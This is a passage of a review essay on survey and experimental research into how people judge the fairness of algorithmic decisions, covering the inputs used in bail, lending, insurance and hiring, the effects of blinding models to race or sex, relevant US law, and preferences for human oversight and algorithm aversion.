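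In the first survey, 485 people each considered one kind of decision. They rated how fair each input was and how far it had the eight properties from the earlier bail survey, such as whether it was relevant and whether it resulted from the person's own choices. The bail part repeated that survey, and people again largely agreed about only two inputs, the current charges and the defendant's criminal history.

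With neutral answers excluded, a model using the property ratings correctly predicted 82.6% of the bail judgments, compared with 90.5% in the earlier survey. Albach's new analysis gave 90.9% on the old data, so the difference came from the answers, not the method. The new answers may have been noisier, perhaps because different people were working on Mechanical Turk by then.

Albach also tested whether a model fitted to judgments about one kind of decision could predict judgments about another. The first column of results below shows how often a model was right when Albach fitted it to half of the judgments about a decision and tested it on the other half. The second column shows the average accuracy, on the same decision, of models fitted to each of the other five.

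| Decision | Fitted on the same decision | Fitted on the other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| Child protection | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| Hospital care | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Insurance | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| Loans | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Unemployment aid | 77.7% | 77.4% |

The bail survey's weights unexpectedly carried over to other decisions, with accuracy never falling by more than about two percentage points. This is compatible with Kiviat's finding that people judge the same input differently in insurance and lending. People may think speeding tickets are relevant to car insurance but not to a loan, and still judge fairness mainly by relevance in both cases.

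The high figure for loans is less impressive than it looks because five of the ten inputs with the most agreement were loan inputs. When most people give the same answer, a model can do well just by guessing that answer.

A model that used only the relevance ratings often predicted people's fairness ratings as well as a model with all eight properties, while many of the other properties barely beat guessing when used alone. The same was true of the original bail data. But when Albach asked another 425 people to pick reasons for their ratings from the eight properties, at least 30% picked each one. The other reasons may usually accompany relevance, in which case they would add little to a prediction even if people sincerely hold them.

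Albach suspected that people read "relevant" in different ways. So a second group of 585 people answered the same survey, but instead of rating relevance, they rated how far they agreed that using the input "would increase the accuracy" of the decisions. The change should have made little difference if people had read "relevant" as "accurate", but the new ratings should have predicted fairness less well if they had read it as "fair".

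The results suggest that people had read it both ways. The model using all eight properties did worse than before for every decision except hospital care. But belief in accuracy alone still usually predicted fairness better than any combination of the other seven. In a third survey, of 592 people, Albach removed the relevance question without replacing it. The other properties did not predict fairness noticeably better than they had with it. People gave more weight to reliability and to whether the input causes the outcome, but not enough to make up for the missing question.

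There were two exceptions. Among non-white respondents to the second survey who considered hospital care, beliefs about whether an input causes the outcome predicted fairness better than all the other properties together, including accuracy. Among women who considered insurance, belief in accuracy predicted fairness much less well than relevance had in the first survey. Each survey had about 100 people per decision, so these results come from perhaps 30 non-white respondents and 40 women and could be due to chance. They could also be important, since the full sample was 59% male and 68% white.

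The accuracy question is clearer than the relevance question, but the same people still gave both sets of ratings. As in the earlier bail survey, their dislike of an input may have influenced how they rated it.

Albach suggests that accuracy could serve as a measure of a fair process, and that removing inputs people consider unfair might make a system seem less fair by making it less accurate. This goes well beyond the data, because survey respondents never learned how accurate a system actually was and never judged a whole system. If an input improves predictions but most people think it is useless, nothing in the surveys suggests that removing it would bother them.

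### A job labelling dogs

The people in these surveys had no personal stake in the decision. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to give participants a stake by convincing them that an algorithm had decided whether to hire them to label photographs of dogs by breed.

The researchers chose the inputs with a pilot survey of 50 people. Respondents thought eyesight and age were relevant to the job but outside a person's control, and parents' income and occupation were neither relevant nor within a person's control. Inputs rated one point more relevant on a five-point scale were rated about 0.9 points fairer, while whether a person could control the input made no difference. The researchers left out race and sex to avoid legal complications. They then described three algorithms that differed in their inputs and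 stated accuracy. Some participants saw small gaps in accuracy and others saw large ones.

| Algorithm | Inputs | Accuracy (small gaps) | Accuracy (large gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance at labelling dogs | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | Performance, eyesight, age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | Performance, eyesight, age, parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

One group of 114 people, the selectors, each saw two of the algorithms, recommended one for the hiring, and said which was fairer. They strongly preferred Algorithm 2 to Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 3 to Algorithm 2, choosing the more accurate algorithm each time. They also judged Algorithm 3 fairer than either of the others, even though it used parents' income to select people for a job looking at pictures of dogs. Their fairness judgments of Algorithms 1 and 2 did not differ significantly. Neither a reminder that fairness was important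 nor the size of the accuracy gap made a significant difference.

The other 1,404 participants were workers. Each read that a selector had chosen one of the three algorithms. About a third saw no accuracy figures. Everyone labelled ten photographs for 50 cents and gave whatever other information their algorithm supposedly needed. They then learned whether they had got the job, which was to label three more photographs for another 50 cents. Afterwards they rated how fair the procedure was, how justified the decision was and how satisfied they were.

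The researchers also measured the workers' reactions indirectly. Each worker received a $1 bonus and could share some of it with the selector they believed had chosen the algorithm. The researchers counted how many workers gave anything, assuming that people who felt badly treated would be less willing to share. They changed the wording of the question about sharing partway through and analysed only the 928 workers who saw the new version.

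Hired workers gave higher ratings than rejected ones on all three questions, but about the same proportion shared the bonus. They didn't seem to care which algorithm the selector had chosen. The rejected workers did care, though the details depend on the measure:

- **Ratings, with accuracy shown.** Rejected workers were more satisfied with Algorithms 2 and 3 than with Algorithm 1, and more inclined to call the decision justified. The difference in their ratings of fairness itself was not statistically significant.
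- **Ratings, with accuracy hidden.** They rated the three algorithms about the same.
- **Bonus, with accuracy hidden.** Fewer of them shared under Algorithm 3 than under either of the others.
- **Bonus, with large accuracy gaps shown.** More of them shared under Algorithm 3 than under Algorithm 1, and more still under Algorithm 2.
- **Bonus, with small accuracy gaps shown.** There were no significant differences.

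Telling people about accuracy did help Algorithm 3, which used parents' income. With no figures, rejected workers were least generous to the selectors who had supposedly chosen it. When the figures showed large gaps in accuracy, they were more generous to those selectors than to the ones who had chosen Algorithm 1. The figures may have given the selector an excuse, since a worker who sees 94.7% accuracy at least knows why someone wanted their father's income. But the figures only partly made up for the odd inputs. In the large-gap version, Algorithm 3 was almost 13 points more accurate than Algorithm 2, yet fewer rejected workers rewarded the selector for choosing it.

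The researchers also expected people to object when an input counted against them personally, and this was true of eyesight. Workers who reported poor eyesight gave ratings about one point lower on a five-point scale than everyone else, a bigger difference than the one between hired and rejected workers. Workers whose parents had low incomes gave ratings close to the average, and age made little difference either. Perhaps workers could tell how poor eyesight would hurt their chances but not how having poor parents would, since the researchers never told them how the algorithm would use their answers.

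Another possible explanation is that people who struggle to see the photographs enjoyed the task less, or rated it lower, whichever algorithm made the decision. The researchers asked about eyesight only when the algorithm supposedly used it, so the study has no comparison group of workers with poor eyesight judged by Algorithm 1.

The researchers deceived the participants. They never built an algorithm, invented the accuracy figures and hired people at random, then explained this to everyone at the end. Random hiring was a big advantage because it should have made hired and rejected workers alike on average before the decision. But participants who suspected the truth would have had little reason to care about the inputs. The stakes were also tiny, since a rejected worker lost only the chance to earn 50 cents. The researchers note that they can't tell how people would react if more were at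 stake, and that large payments would have raised ethical concerns about pressuring people to take part.

### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

Kiviat's respondents read that every input helped to predict insurance claims or missed loan payments, but most still rejected the use of grocery purchases, social media and race. This is compatible with Albach's finding that belief in an input's accuracy predicts whether people judge it fair, because the two can be closely linked even when most people reject the input. Suppose that 20 people in 100 think grocery receipts would help an insurer predict claims, and the same 20 think using them is fair. Belief in accuracy then predicts every judgment perfectly, but 80% still reject the input.

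Kiviat also had no comparison group that heard nothing about statistics. The announcement may well have raised approval, as Kiviat thinks likely, but not enough for most people to accept the inputs. The Broward surveys are consistent with this. Approval of using race doubled when respondents assumed it improved accuracy, but a majority still opposed it.

#### Believing a claim of accuracy

People who are told that an input is accurate may not believe it. Albach measured beliefs that people already held, whereas Kiviat's respondents had only the company's word, because the survey said that the insurer or lender had done its own statistical analysis. The company wanted to use the data and charge some customers more, so unsurprisingly some respondents didn't believe the correlation existed.

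Some people probably reject an input because they doubt that it works, but that doesn't explain every rejection. The Broward question asked people to assume that the input worked, and most still wouldn't accept race. Some of Kiviat's respondents also objected to inputs that they agreed were predictive. Some Broward respondents may not have made the assumption, though, so the survey doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many people would reject an input they believed worked.

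#### Seeing why an input matters

Many people seem to want to understand how an input is connected to the outcome, and are reluctant to accept that a connection exists just because a company or researcher says so. One of Kiviat's respondents, who objected to insurers using credit scores, said that missing a credit card payment, or even losing a house to foreclosure, had no effect on how safely they drove. American Express ran into a similar problem when the press criticised it for using data about where people shopped to set their credit limits. A spokesperson replied that "it's purely math", a kind of answer that most of Kiviat's respondents did not rely on.

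The hiring experiment provides the best evidence for this explanation, because the researchers assigned algorithms to workers at random and stated the accuracy of each. The relevance of eyesight to identifying dogs in photographs is obvious, but the relevance of parents' income is not, and a 13-percentage-point gain in accuracy didn't fully compensate for that. This suggests that visible relevance matters in addition to accuracy, at least to people whom the algorithm turned down.

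If people accept an input more readily when they understand its connection to the outcome, that would also be why explanations can persuade them. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2020), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, gave some Americans a short passage on why a bail tool might need to know a defendant's race. The passage said police often arrest black men for minor violations while letting white men go, so the same number of arrests means different things for the two groups. Support for using race rose, and many supporters said the tool would make better predictions. But the passage also warned that ignoring race could lead to worse outcomes for black defendants, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from understanding the connection.

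Albach's survey can't separate accuracy from visible relevance, because people probably believe an input improves accuracy mostly when they can see how it would. Few people have any other way to judge. Someone who thinks unpaid bills predict unpaid loans has almost certainly never looked at a lender's data. So when Albach's respondents said an input would increase accuracy, they may usually have meant it made sense to them. On this reading, Albach and Kiviat found much the same thing, and the difference appears only when people are shown a prediction that works for no obvious reason.

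#### Who is being asked

The selectors in the hiring experiment cared much more about accuracy than the workers did. The selectors' job was to recommend a good algorithm, and they would never face its decision. Rejected workers were less convinced by accuracy, and hired workers didn't much mind either way. This fits older research on procedural justice, since someone who got the job has less reason to examine how they were chosen.

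If the difference is real, it should worry organisations that ask their own staff which inputs are acceptable, since the staff are in the selectors' position. Bail surveys may have a similar problem, because most respondents probably don't expect to be defendants. Kiviat's respondents could more easily imagine being subject to the decisions, as most American adults drive and many borrow money.

I would put less weight on this explanation than on visible relevance, though.

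The selectors chose between two algorithms, while the workers rated one algorithm or decided whether to give money away. A forced choice that shows accuracy figures is likely to bring out a preference for accuracy that a rating scale would miss. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question.

#### How large the gain is

The size of the improvement also matters, but not all the studies specified it. Participants in the Broward surveys were told only that predictions would be more accurate, and those in Kiviat's study only that each input helped to predict. In the hiring experiment, stated accuracy rose by more than 20 points between Algorithms 1 and 3 in the large-gap version and by about 6 points in the small-gap version. Only the large gaps produced significant differences in how many rejected workers shared the bonus.

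Real gains from a disputed input can be much smaller. Dropping age from the Michigan bail scale, for example, lowered its AUC by only 0.015. If people respond mainly to large gains, we can infer little about such cases from the experiment's most favourable results for accuracy. But the small-gap result is weak evidence that people ignore small gains. If the researchers divided the 928 workers evenly, only about 50 rejected workers saw each algorithm with each set of figures, too few to detect a modest effect.

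## Do people object to race and sex as such, or to their effects?

In the 2016 bail survey, 58% of respondents would not call race a fair input, even assuming it improved accuracy. They could have had either of two reasons. Some people think it is wrong in itself to treat someone differently because of their race or sex. Others think it is wrong because it usually makes things worse for groups that are already disadvantaged, and they might accept it where it helped those groups.

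American lawyers have argued for decades over the same two ideas as readings of the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the US Constitution that bars states from denying people equal protection of the law. Anticlassification is the view that the clause forbids the government to sort people by race or sex. Antisubordination is the view that it forbids policies that keep disadvantaged groups down. Nyarko and colleagues give the example of a public university that automatically gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 100. This is discrimination on the anticlassification view, but not necessarily on the antisubordination view, because the points reduce inequality.

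The two views usually lead to the same verdict. School segregation both classified children by race and harmed black children, so people could condemn it without choosing between the views. Similarly, someone who dislikes a race-based bail score may never have needed to work out which view they hold.

### What blinding can cost

The two views lead to different conclusions when hiding race or sex from a model harms a disadvantaged group. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women have the same criminal record, and that 40% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend if released. A model that uses sex estimates a risk of 40% for the men and 20% for the women. A model that doesn't use sex cannot distinguish them, so it gives everyone the average, 30%.

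If the court detains everyone whose score is above 25%, it will jail all 2,000 people when it uses the blinded model. Half of them are women whose true risk is below the threshold, and 800 of those women would not have reoffended. If the model used sex as an input, the court would release all the women, and 200 of them would reoffend.

Someone who cares about the effects on women will probably want the model to use sex here. But a man in jail can then point to a woman with the same record who is at home only because of her sex. He may also be one of the 600 men who would not have reoffended, in which case he is in jail because other men reoffend.

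Blinding doesn't always hurt women, even with these numbers. If the threshold were 35%, the court would release everyone under the blinded model. Adding sex would change nothing for the women but would send all the men to jail. So the effect of blinding on a group depends on the court's threshold as well as the group's true risk.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in medical data. It estimates the risk of diabetes for 18,000 Americans from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above roughly 1.5%. The blinded model, which leaves out race and ethnicity, gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, so a doctor who followed it would not offer a test. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. Overall,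 the blinded model would deny a useful test to nearly 14% of Asian patients and recommend a test that does more harm than good to about 9% of white patients.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the economists' general case for including race. It argues that a preference for fairness should affect what an organisation does with its predictions but not how it makes them. A college that wants strong students and also wants to admit more black students should predict each applicant's performance as well as it can, using race if that helps, and then set a different cutoff for each group. However many black applicants it decides to admit, it will want the ones most likely to do well, and better predictions help to find them. The paper uses a college admissions example to show that including race can improve both equity and efficiency.

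This argument holds only if using race changes how applicants rank within a group. If race only raised or lowered every black applicant's prediction by the same amount, the college would pick the same people with or without it. The ranking changes when the same information means different things in different groups, for example when a test score predicts college grades better for white applicants than for black applicants.

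The case for including race or sex is stronger in medicine than in criminal justice. An accurate diabetes score helps the patient whether it is high or low, while an accurate bail score helps the court but harms the high-risk defendant. Adding sex to the bail model therefore benefits women at men's expense. Anticlassification forbids different cutoffs for different groups, so the economists' argument will not persuade anyone who holds that view.

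### The effect of a short passage

Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people object to race and sex as such or to their effects by telling some of them about the drawbacks of hiding these attributes from an algorithm. In July 2020, they recruited 1,009 Americans through Prolific, a paid-study website, to match the US population on sex, age and ethnicity. Half considered whether a bail tool should use the defendant's race, and half whether it should use the defendant's sex. They could strongly or slightly prefer a tool that used the attribute or one that didn't, or answer "other".

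In a control group that read nothing about the effects of blinding, 90% preferred the race-blind tool (76% of the whole group strongly) and 65% preferred the sex-blind tool. Of those who wanted the tool to use sex, 55% wrote that women are less likely to commit crimes. These percentages are rough, because the control group had only 126 people and presumably about half of them answered each question.

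Another 120 people first read a passage about some experts' views. In the race version, the experts argued that unequal policing makes a black man's arrest record less informative (see the previous section). In the sex version, they argued that women are much less likely than men to commit violent crimes, so a sex-blind tool exaggerates the danger women pose.

The researchers scored answers from -3 (strong preference for the blinded tool) to 3 (strong preference for the other tool). After reading the passage, people averaged close to 0 for both race and sex. The control group's percentages imply an average of about -2.2 for race, so the passage moved opinion by roughly two points on a scale that spans six. The change for sex was smaller and barely statistically significant.

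The researchers describe people who had read the passage as largely ambivalent. But nobody could choose a neutral answer, so an average near 0 means the group was split between the tools. That is still a big change from 90% preferring one tool.

They then repeated the experiment with 209 computer scientists in August 2020 and 249 practising lawyers in September. Both groups started with views similar to the public's, and the passage had a similar effect on them. The lawyers' results surprised the researchers, because lawyers have been among the strongest defenders of blinding on principle.

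### What were people objecting to?

When respondents explained their views in their own words, they mostly gave reasons of principle. Hardly anyone mentioned which defendants would end up in jail. One respondent called judging danger by race "morally wrong, and in some cases, illegal to do".

The researchers then made everyone choose between two reasons for blinding. One was that categorising people by race is wrong, because it means judging a black defendant by what other black defendants have done. The other was that using race could lead courts to detain more black defendants. In the control group, 25% chose the reason about detention, compared with 32% of everyone else. The researchers call people who chose it "closet consequentialists", because they cared about consequences but had rarely said so unprompted. They may have kept quiet because people who reason from consequences can seem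 less moral, as other research has found.

The passage changed the most minds among closet consequentialists, but it also changed some among people who chose principle as their reason. So some people who say using race is simply wrong will reconsider when they hear that ignoring it can hurt black defendants. The comparison between the two groups is less reliable than the overall result, because people chose their reason after reading the passage, and the passage may have influenced their choice.

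A larger group of 613 people saw release rates instead of an argument. The blinded tool always released 50% of black and 50% of white defendants. The tool that used race released between 30% and 70% of black defendants, and its release rate for white defendants fell as the rate for black defendants rose. People who considered sex saw the same numbers, with women in place of black defendants and men in place of white defendants. Support for using race or sex rose with the share of black or female defendants released, as the antisubordination view predicts.

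Yet none of these numbers produced as much support for using race as the passage did, even when the tool released 70% of black defendants. The researchers suspect that people found the passage's examples easier to relate to. Another possible explanation is that the passage gave a reason for treating the groups differently, namely that the same record reflects a different risk in each. Without that reason, a tool that releases 70% of one group and 30% of the other looks like favouritism. Among people who had read the passage and preferred the race-specific tool, only two clearly said it was because more black defendants would go free, while others wrote that it would make better predictions. Many of them may have wanted the tool to judge people correctly rather than to help a disadvantaged group.

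The researchers also argue that people oppose using race because they assume it will hurt black defendants. Their evidence is that the control group gave almost the same answers as people who had read that the race-specific tool would release fewer black defendants. But people who object to race on principle would also answer the same way in both cases. And 76% of the control group already chose the strongest available answer against the tool, so reading that it would release fewer black defendants could not have lowered support much further.

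The experiment is good evidence that many people's opposition to using race and sex as inputs is not absolute, but weaker evidence about what they care about instead.

### Choosing between unequal models

Nyarko and colleagues overstate the findings of an earlier experiment when they describe it as showing a general preference for blinded models even when the results are unequal. In that experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues showed 502 Mechanical Turk workers two models for bail decisions. Each model treated black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. For example, one model ignored race but released 65% of one group and 41% of the other, while the second used race and released 53% of both. The researchers randomly varied which group did worse.

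None of the trade-offs involving race produced a statistically significant preference, and at least 24% of people favoured each side. Only about 40 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for blinding. But there was clearly no consensus like the one in Nyarko's control group, where people had no reason to think blinding had a downside.

People also rated each model separately. 81% called the race-blind model mostly or completely fair when it released fewer white defendants, but only 51% did when it released fewer black defendants. Anyone who cared only about whether the model used race should have given both versions the same rating. The gap suggests that the effects on black defendants mattered to many people, although it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

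Very few people explained their choice by mentioning which group did worse. One person who did thought a model that hurt white defendants "may be a wash", since the bail system as a whole hurts black people more. Most participants seem to have assumed that a model without race as an input was not influenced by race. When a race-blind model had unequal results, only 6% of the written answers suggested that race or some other sensitive attribute must be affecting it. Some of the support for blinding may therefore depend on the belief that it removes the influence of the hidden attribute.

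People who care about effects don't necessarily want equal results for every group. Tong, Jung and colleagues (*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, 2026) surveyed 85 people in late 2023 and early 2024 about a system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when they read nothing about differences between them, or read that there were none. When they read that a model trained on only one race did better than a model trained on only the other, they tended to think the final system was fairer if it kept that gap.

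This is a little strange, because one of the alternatives would have raised the worse-off group to the higher accuracy without any stated harm to anyone. Perhaps participants didn't believe that was possible. The researchers recruited them through an engineering department, graduate dormitories and data science groups, so many probably had views about what a model can do. The survey didn't vary whether the system used race, so it can show only that people judge a gap partly by what they think caused it.

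### How settled are these preferences?

Nyarko's respondents read a single passage, which is very different from thinking the issue through. The passage gave only one side, attributed it to experts, and ended by claiming that blinding itself "discriminates on the basis of race". Respondents answered immediately afterwards, and nobody asked them again a week later. Some of the change in responses may have been politeness towards the experts.

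The passage also left out a serious objection. It described what would happen if the data measured crime properly, but courts usually have records of new arrests, not of new crimes. If police arrest black men more readily, they will also do so after a court releases them, and a model that uses race may learn to give black defendants higher scores. A fair test of people's considered views would include this objection.

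Discussion doesn't reliably lead people to agree. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, surveyed 87 students in two computer science classes before and after an hour-long lecture and discussion. One question was whether a program that recommends courses should use students' gender if this made the recommendations more accurate but made women less likely to see science courses.

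After a lecture by Pierson, the class's average support for using gender rose from about 1.9 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale. The rise surprised Pierson, who thought it might reflect the discussion of how other inputs can reveal a person's gender anyway. The class had begun in fairly strong agreement against using gender, and its answers were more spread out afterward. Only 8% of students said their views hadn't changed at all, and 74% said that at least one had changed slightly. There was no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much the lecture contributed to these changes.

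An hour of teaching thus moved opinion much less than Nyarko's short passage did. One likely reason is that Pierson's students knew that using gender would steer women away from science, whereas Nyarko's respondents read that ignoring sex would keep women in jail unnecessarily. If people care about effects on women, they should resist using gender in the first case and be more open to it in the second, which is what happened. But recommending a course differs too much from jailing someone for this comparison to settle the question.

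Pierson also found that women opposed using gender more strongly than men did. The gap was 1.1 points among 163 people who answered through social media and email lists, and 0.5 points among 573 people in a Google survey. It persisted among the students after the lecture. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found almost no difference between men and women in their average ratings of eight bail inputs. The results are compatible because Pierson's question described a specific harm to women and the bail survey didn't. People may be quicker to object to an input when they can see how it would hurt people like them.

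### What the law allows

American law, like the public, is stricter about race than about sex. Under the Equal Protection Clause, a government policy that treats people differently by race must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, a test called strict scrutiny. A policy that treats people differently by sex need only be substantially related to an important interest.

The best-known case about sex in a risk score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that a judge's use of COMPAS risk scores at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the formula was secret and partly because the scores took gender into account. The court unanimously rejected his claim. Loomis and the state agreed that men reoffend more often on average, and the court concluded that considering sex made the scores more accurate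 (MPR News, *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender*, 2016). It also found that Loomis had not shown that his sex affected his sentence (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

The court decided only the due process question, not whether using sex violates equal protection, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling did not concern race, but the court required reports that include COMPAS scores to warn judges that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

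Nyarko and colleagues propose that policymakers build each model with and without the sensitive attribute, and include the attribute only if doing so benefits the protected group. They admit this may be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test because no black candidate had scored high enough for promotion. The researchers point out that New Haven took away something the successful candidates had already earned, whereas designers could compare models on old data before scoring anyone.

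The law has since become less favourable to their proposal. In 2020, they could cite university admissions as the main example of a race-conscious policy that survived strict scrutiny. In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules against neutrally worded policies that hurt some groups more than others. Both changes move the law towards anticlassification, though neither settled whether a court may give an algorithm a defendant's race.

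In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, which predates the Harvard decision, the law professor Pauline Kim argues that much of what designers do to reduce bias isn't discrimination at all. They might notice that their data under-represent a group and collect more data on it, or choose a better outcome for the model to predict. They need to think about race to do this, but they don't treat any individual differently because of it. Kim adds that many models can perform equally well on the same task, so nobody is entitled to the result that one particular model would have given them.

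This defence is weaker for a model that uses a person's race when it scores them. Kim considers that a legal grey area, with strong arguments that some such uses are lawful. The economists' proposal would be even harder to defend, because it uses race as an input and also sets a different cutoff for each group.

Some laws require blinding, such as the race-blind charging law California passed in 2022. Prosecutors must first review a case with information about race removed from the file. The state's attorney general issued guidelines for the law in 2024. Researchers are still working out how to evaluate such policies, as in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026).

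## How much do inputs matter beside the outcome, human oversight and dislike of machines?

People who are refused a bank loan rarely know which inputs the bank used. They know the outcome, and they may know whether a computer made the decision and whether a person will review it if they complain. Surveys that ask only about inputs can't show how much inputs matter compared with these other factors. The few studies that vary several factors at once suggest that the answer depends heavily on the input. Using someone's race can reduce a decision's perceived legitimacy more than a bad result does, whereas using data from an unpopular source reduces it less than a ten-point rise in the error rate does.

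### Do people dislike algorithms as such?

In the 2015 study that gave algorithm aversion its name, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice forecasts and then saw the right answers. Others made practice forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely than the rest to stake their bonus on it. The model used the same inputs in every group, so people who abandoned it were reacting to its mistakes.

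Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after getting advice. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and their preference for it weakened when the alternative was their own judgment.

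Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile such results in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which combines 442 effects from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than a human and the decision didn't need to take account of the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of patients who want a human doctor even when an AI is better at spotting skin cancer, because they feel their own circumstances matter. People probably think bail and hiring decisions should take account of the individual too. Many of the Germans who explained their opinions of such programs wrote that everyone is unique.

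A second large meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a smaller average dislike of AI among consumers, 0.21 standard deviations across 440 effects. It argues that this resistance is changing quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Only 67 of the effects came from measuring what people did rather than what they said. The average also covers so many different uses of AI that it is a poor guide to any one of them.

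It's unclear whether people dislike algorithms more or less when they have to act on the output. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports that the second group strongly prefers human advice. But Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu found in 2023 that people who said they preferred human advice did not necessarily use it more. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), participants who evaluated human and algorithmic answers to economic questions showed no general preference for the human ones.

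Aversion also seems fairly easy to reduce. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments that tried to reduce it and found an average effect of 0.23, about the size of the average aversion among consumers. Dislike of machines can still matter, but its effect is usually modest, and people sometimes prefer machines.

### The person's own result

Whether a decision favours the person judging it seems to matter more. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how the organisation had built the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates for different groups. They then submitted their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers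 had made up the algorithm and chosen the results at random, and told the workers so at the end.

Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. This gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, several times the average dislike of AI in the meta-analyses. Seeing a table of unequal error rates across racial groups had a smaller effect, lowering ratings by 0.40 points. Half the workers saw nearly equal rates, while the rest saw rates that ranged from 0.7% for white people to 6.7% for Native Americans and 14.1% for people in the "other" racial category.

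Self-interest may not explain all of the effect of failing. Workers who know they do good work have some reason to think an algorithm that fails them is inaccurate, and about three quarters of the participants had expected to pass. But failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. The ratings of the 70 people with more than a bachelor's degree barely depended on whether they passed. The researchers hope this means education helps people look past their own interests, but the sample is small for that conclusion.

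Descriptions of how the organisation had built the algorithm had almost no effect on fairness ratings. The researchers varied who designed it, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, whether staff reviewed its decisions, and whether the organisation published details such as the inputs. Together these explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The researchers suspect that workers didn't believe the descriptions or didn't know how to interpret them. One worker wrote that the process needed human oversight, while another liked that there was no human error.

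This does not show that inputs hardly matter, because the experiment never varied them. Workers in the open version read that the organisation published the inputs, but did not learn what they were. The 2024 hiring experiment did vary the inputs, and only the rejected workers seemed to care. So a person's result may affect how closely they look at the inputs, as well as affecting their acceptance directly.

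### Who makes the decision?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, examined how much human involvement people want in decisions by public bodies. They gave 1,598 American Mechanical Turk workers three short scenarios about where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four degrees of human involvement, which was the same in all three scenarios: a human decided alone; a human always made their own analysis alongside the algorithm's; a human usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes checked it; or the algorithm decided alone and nobody could overrule it. The table gives average fairness ratings from 1 to 7.

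| Decision | Human alone | Algorithm, human always analyses too | Algorithm, human sometimes checks | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police patrols | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admission | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Participants thought it fairest for a human and an algorithm to both analyse every case, and least fair for the algorithm to decide alone. But the differences were small. Replacing a human with an algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.25 points overall, roughly a quarter of the drop from failing the qualification in the other experiment, and every average rating was above the middle of the scale.

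People preferred a human and an algorithm together to a human alone, partly because they expected the combination to be more accurate. Expected accuracy didn't explain their dislike of the algorithm deciding alone, since they expected it to be about as accurate as the human. Their objections to the algorithm also can't have come from its using different information, because the descriptions of the facts that went into each decision were the same throughout.

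For police patrols, people rated the human and the algorithm almost equally. The researchers suggest that police violence had made Americans trust officers less. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the force had few black officers. How much people object to an algorithm therefore depends on which people would otherwise decide.

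In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) used a conjoint experiment to compare how much human involvement and accuracy mattered to 1,919 American job seekers. In each of eight rounds, participants chose which of two hiring systems they would rather face. The systems differed in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered four safeguards. The table shows how much each change raised a system's chance of being chosen.

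| Change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
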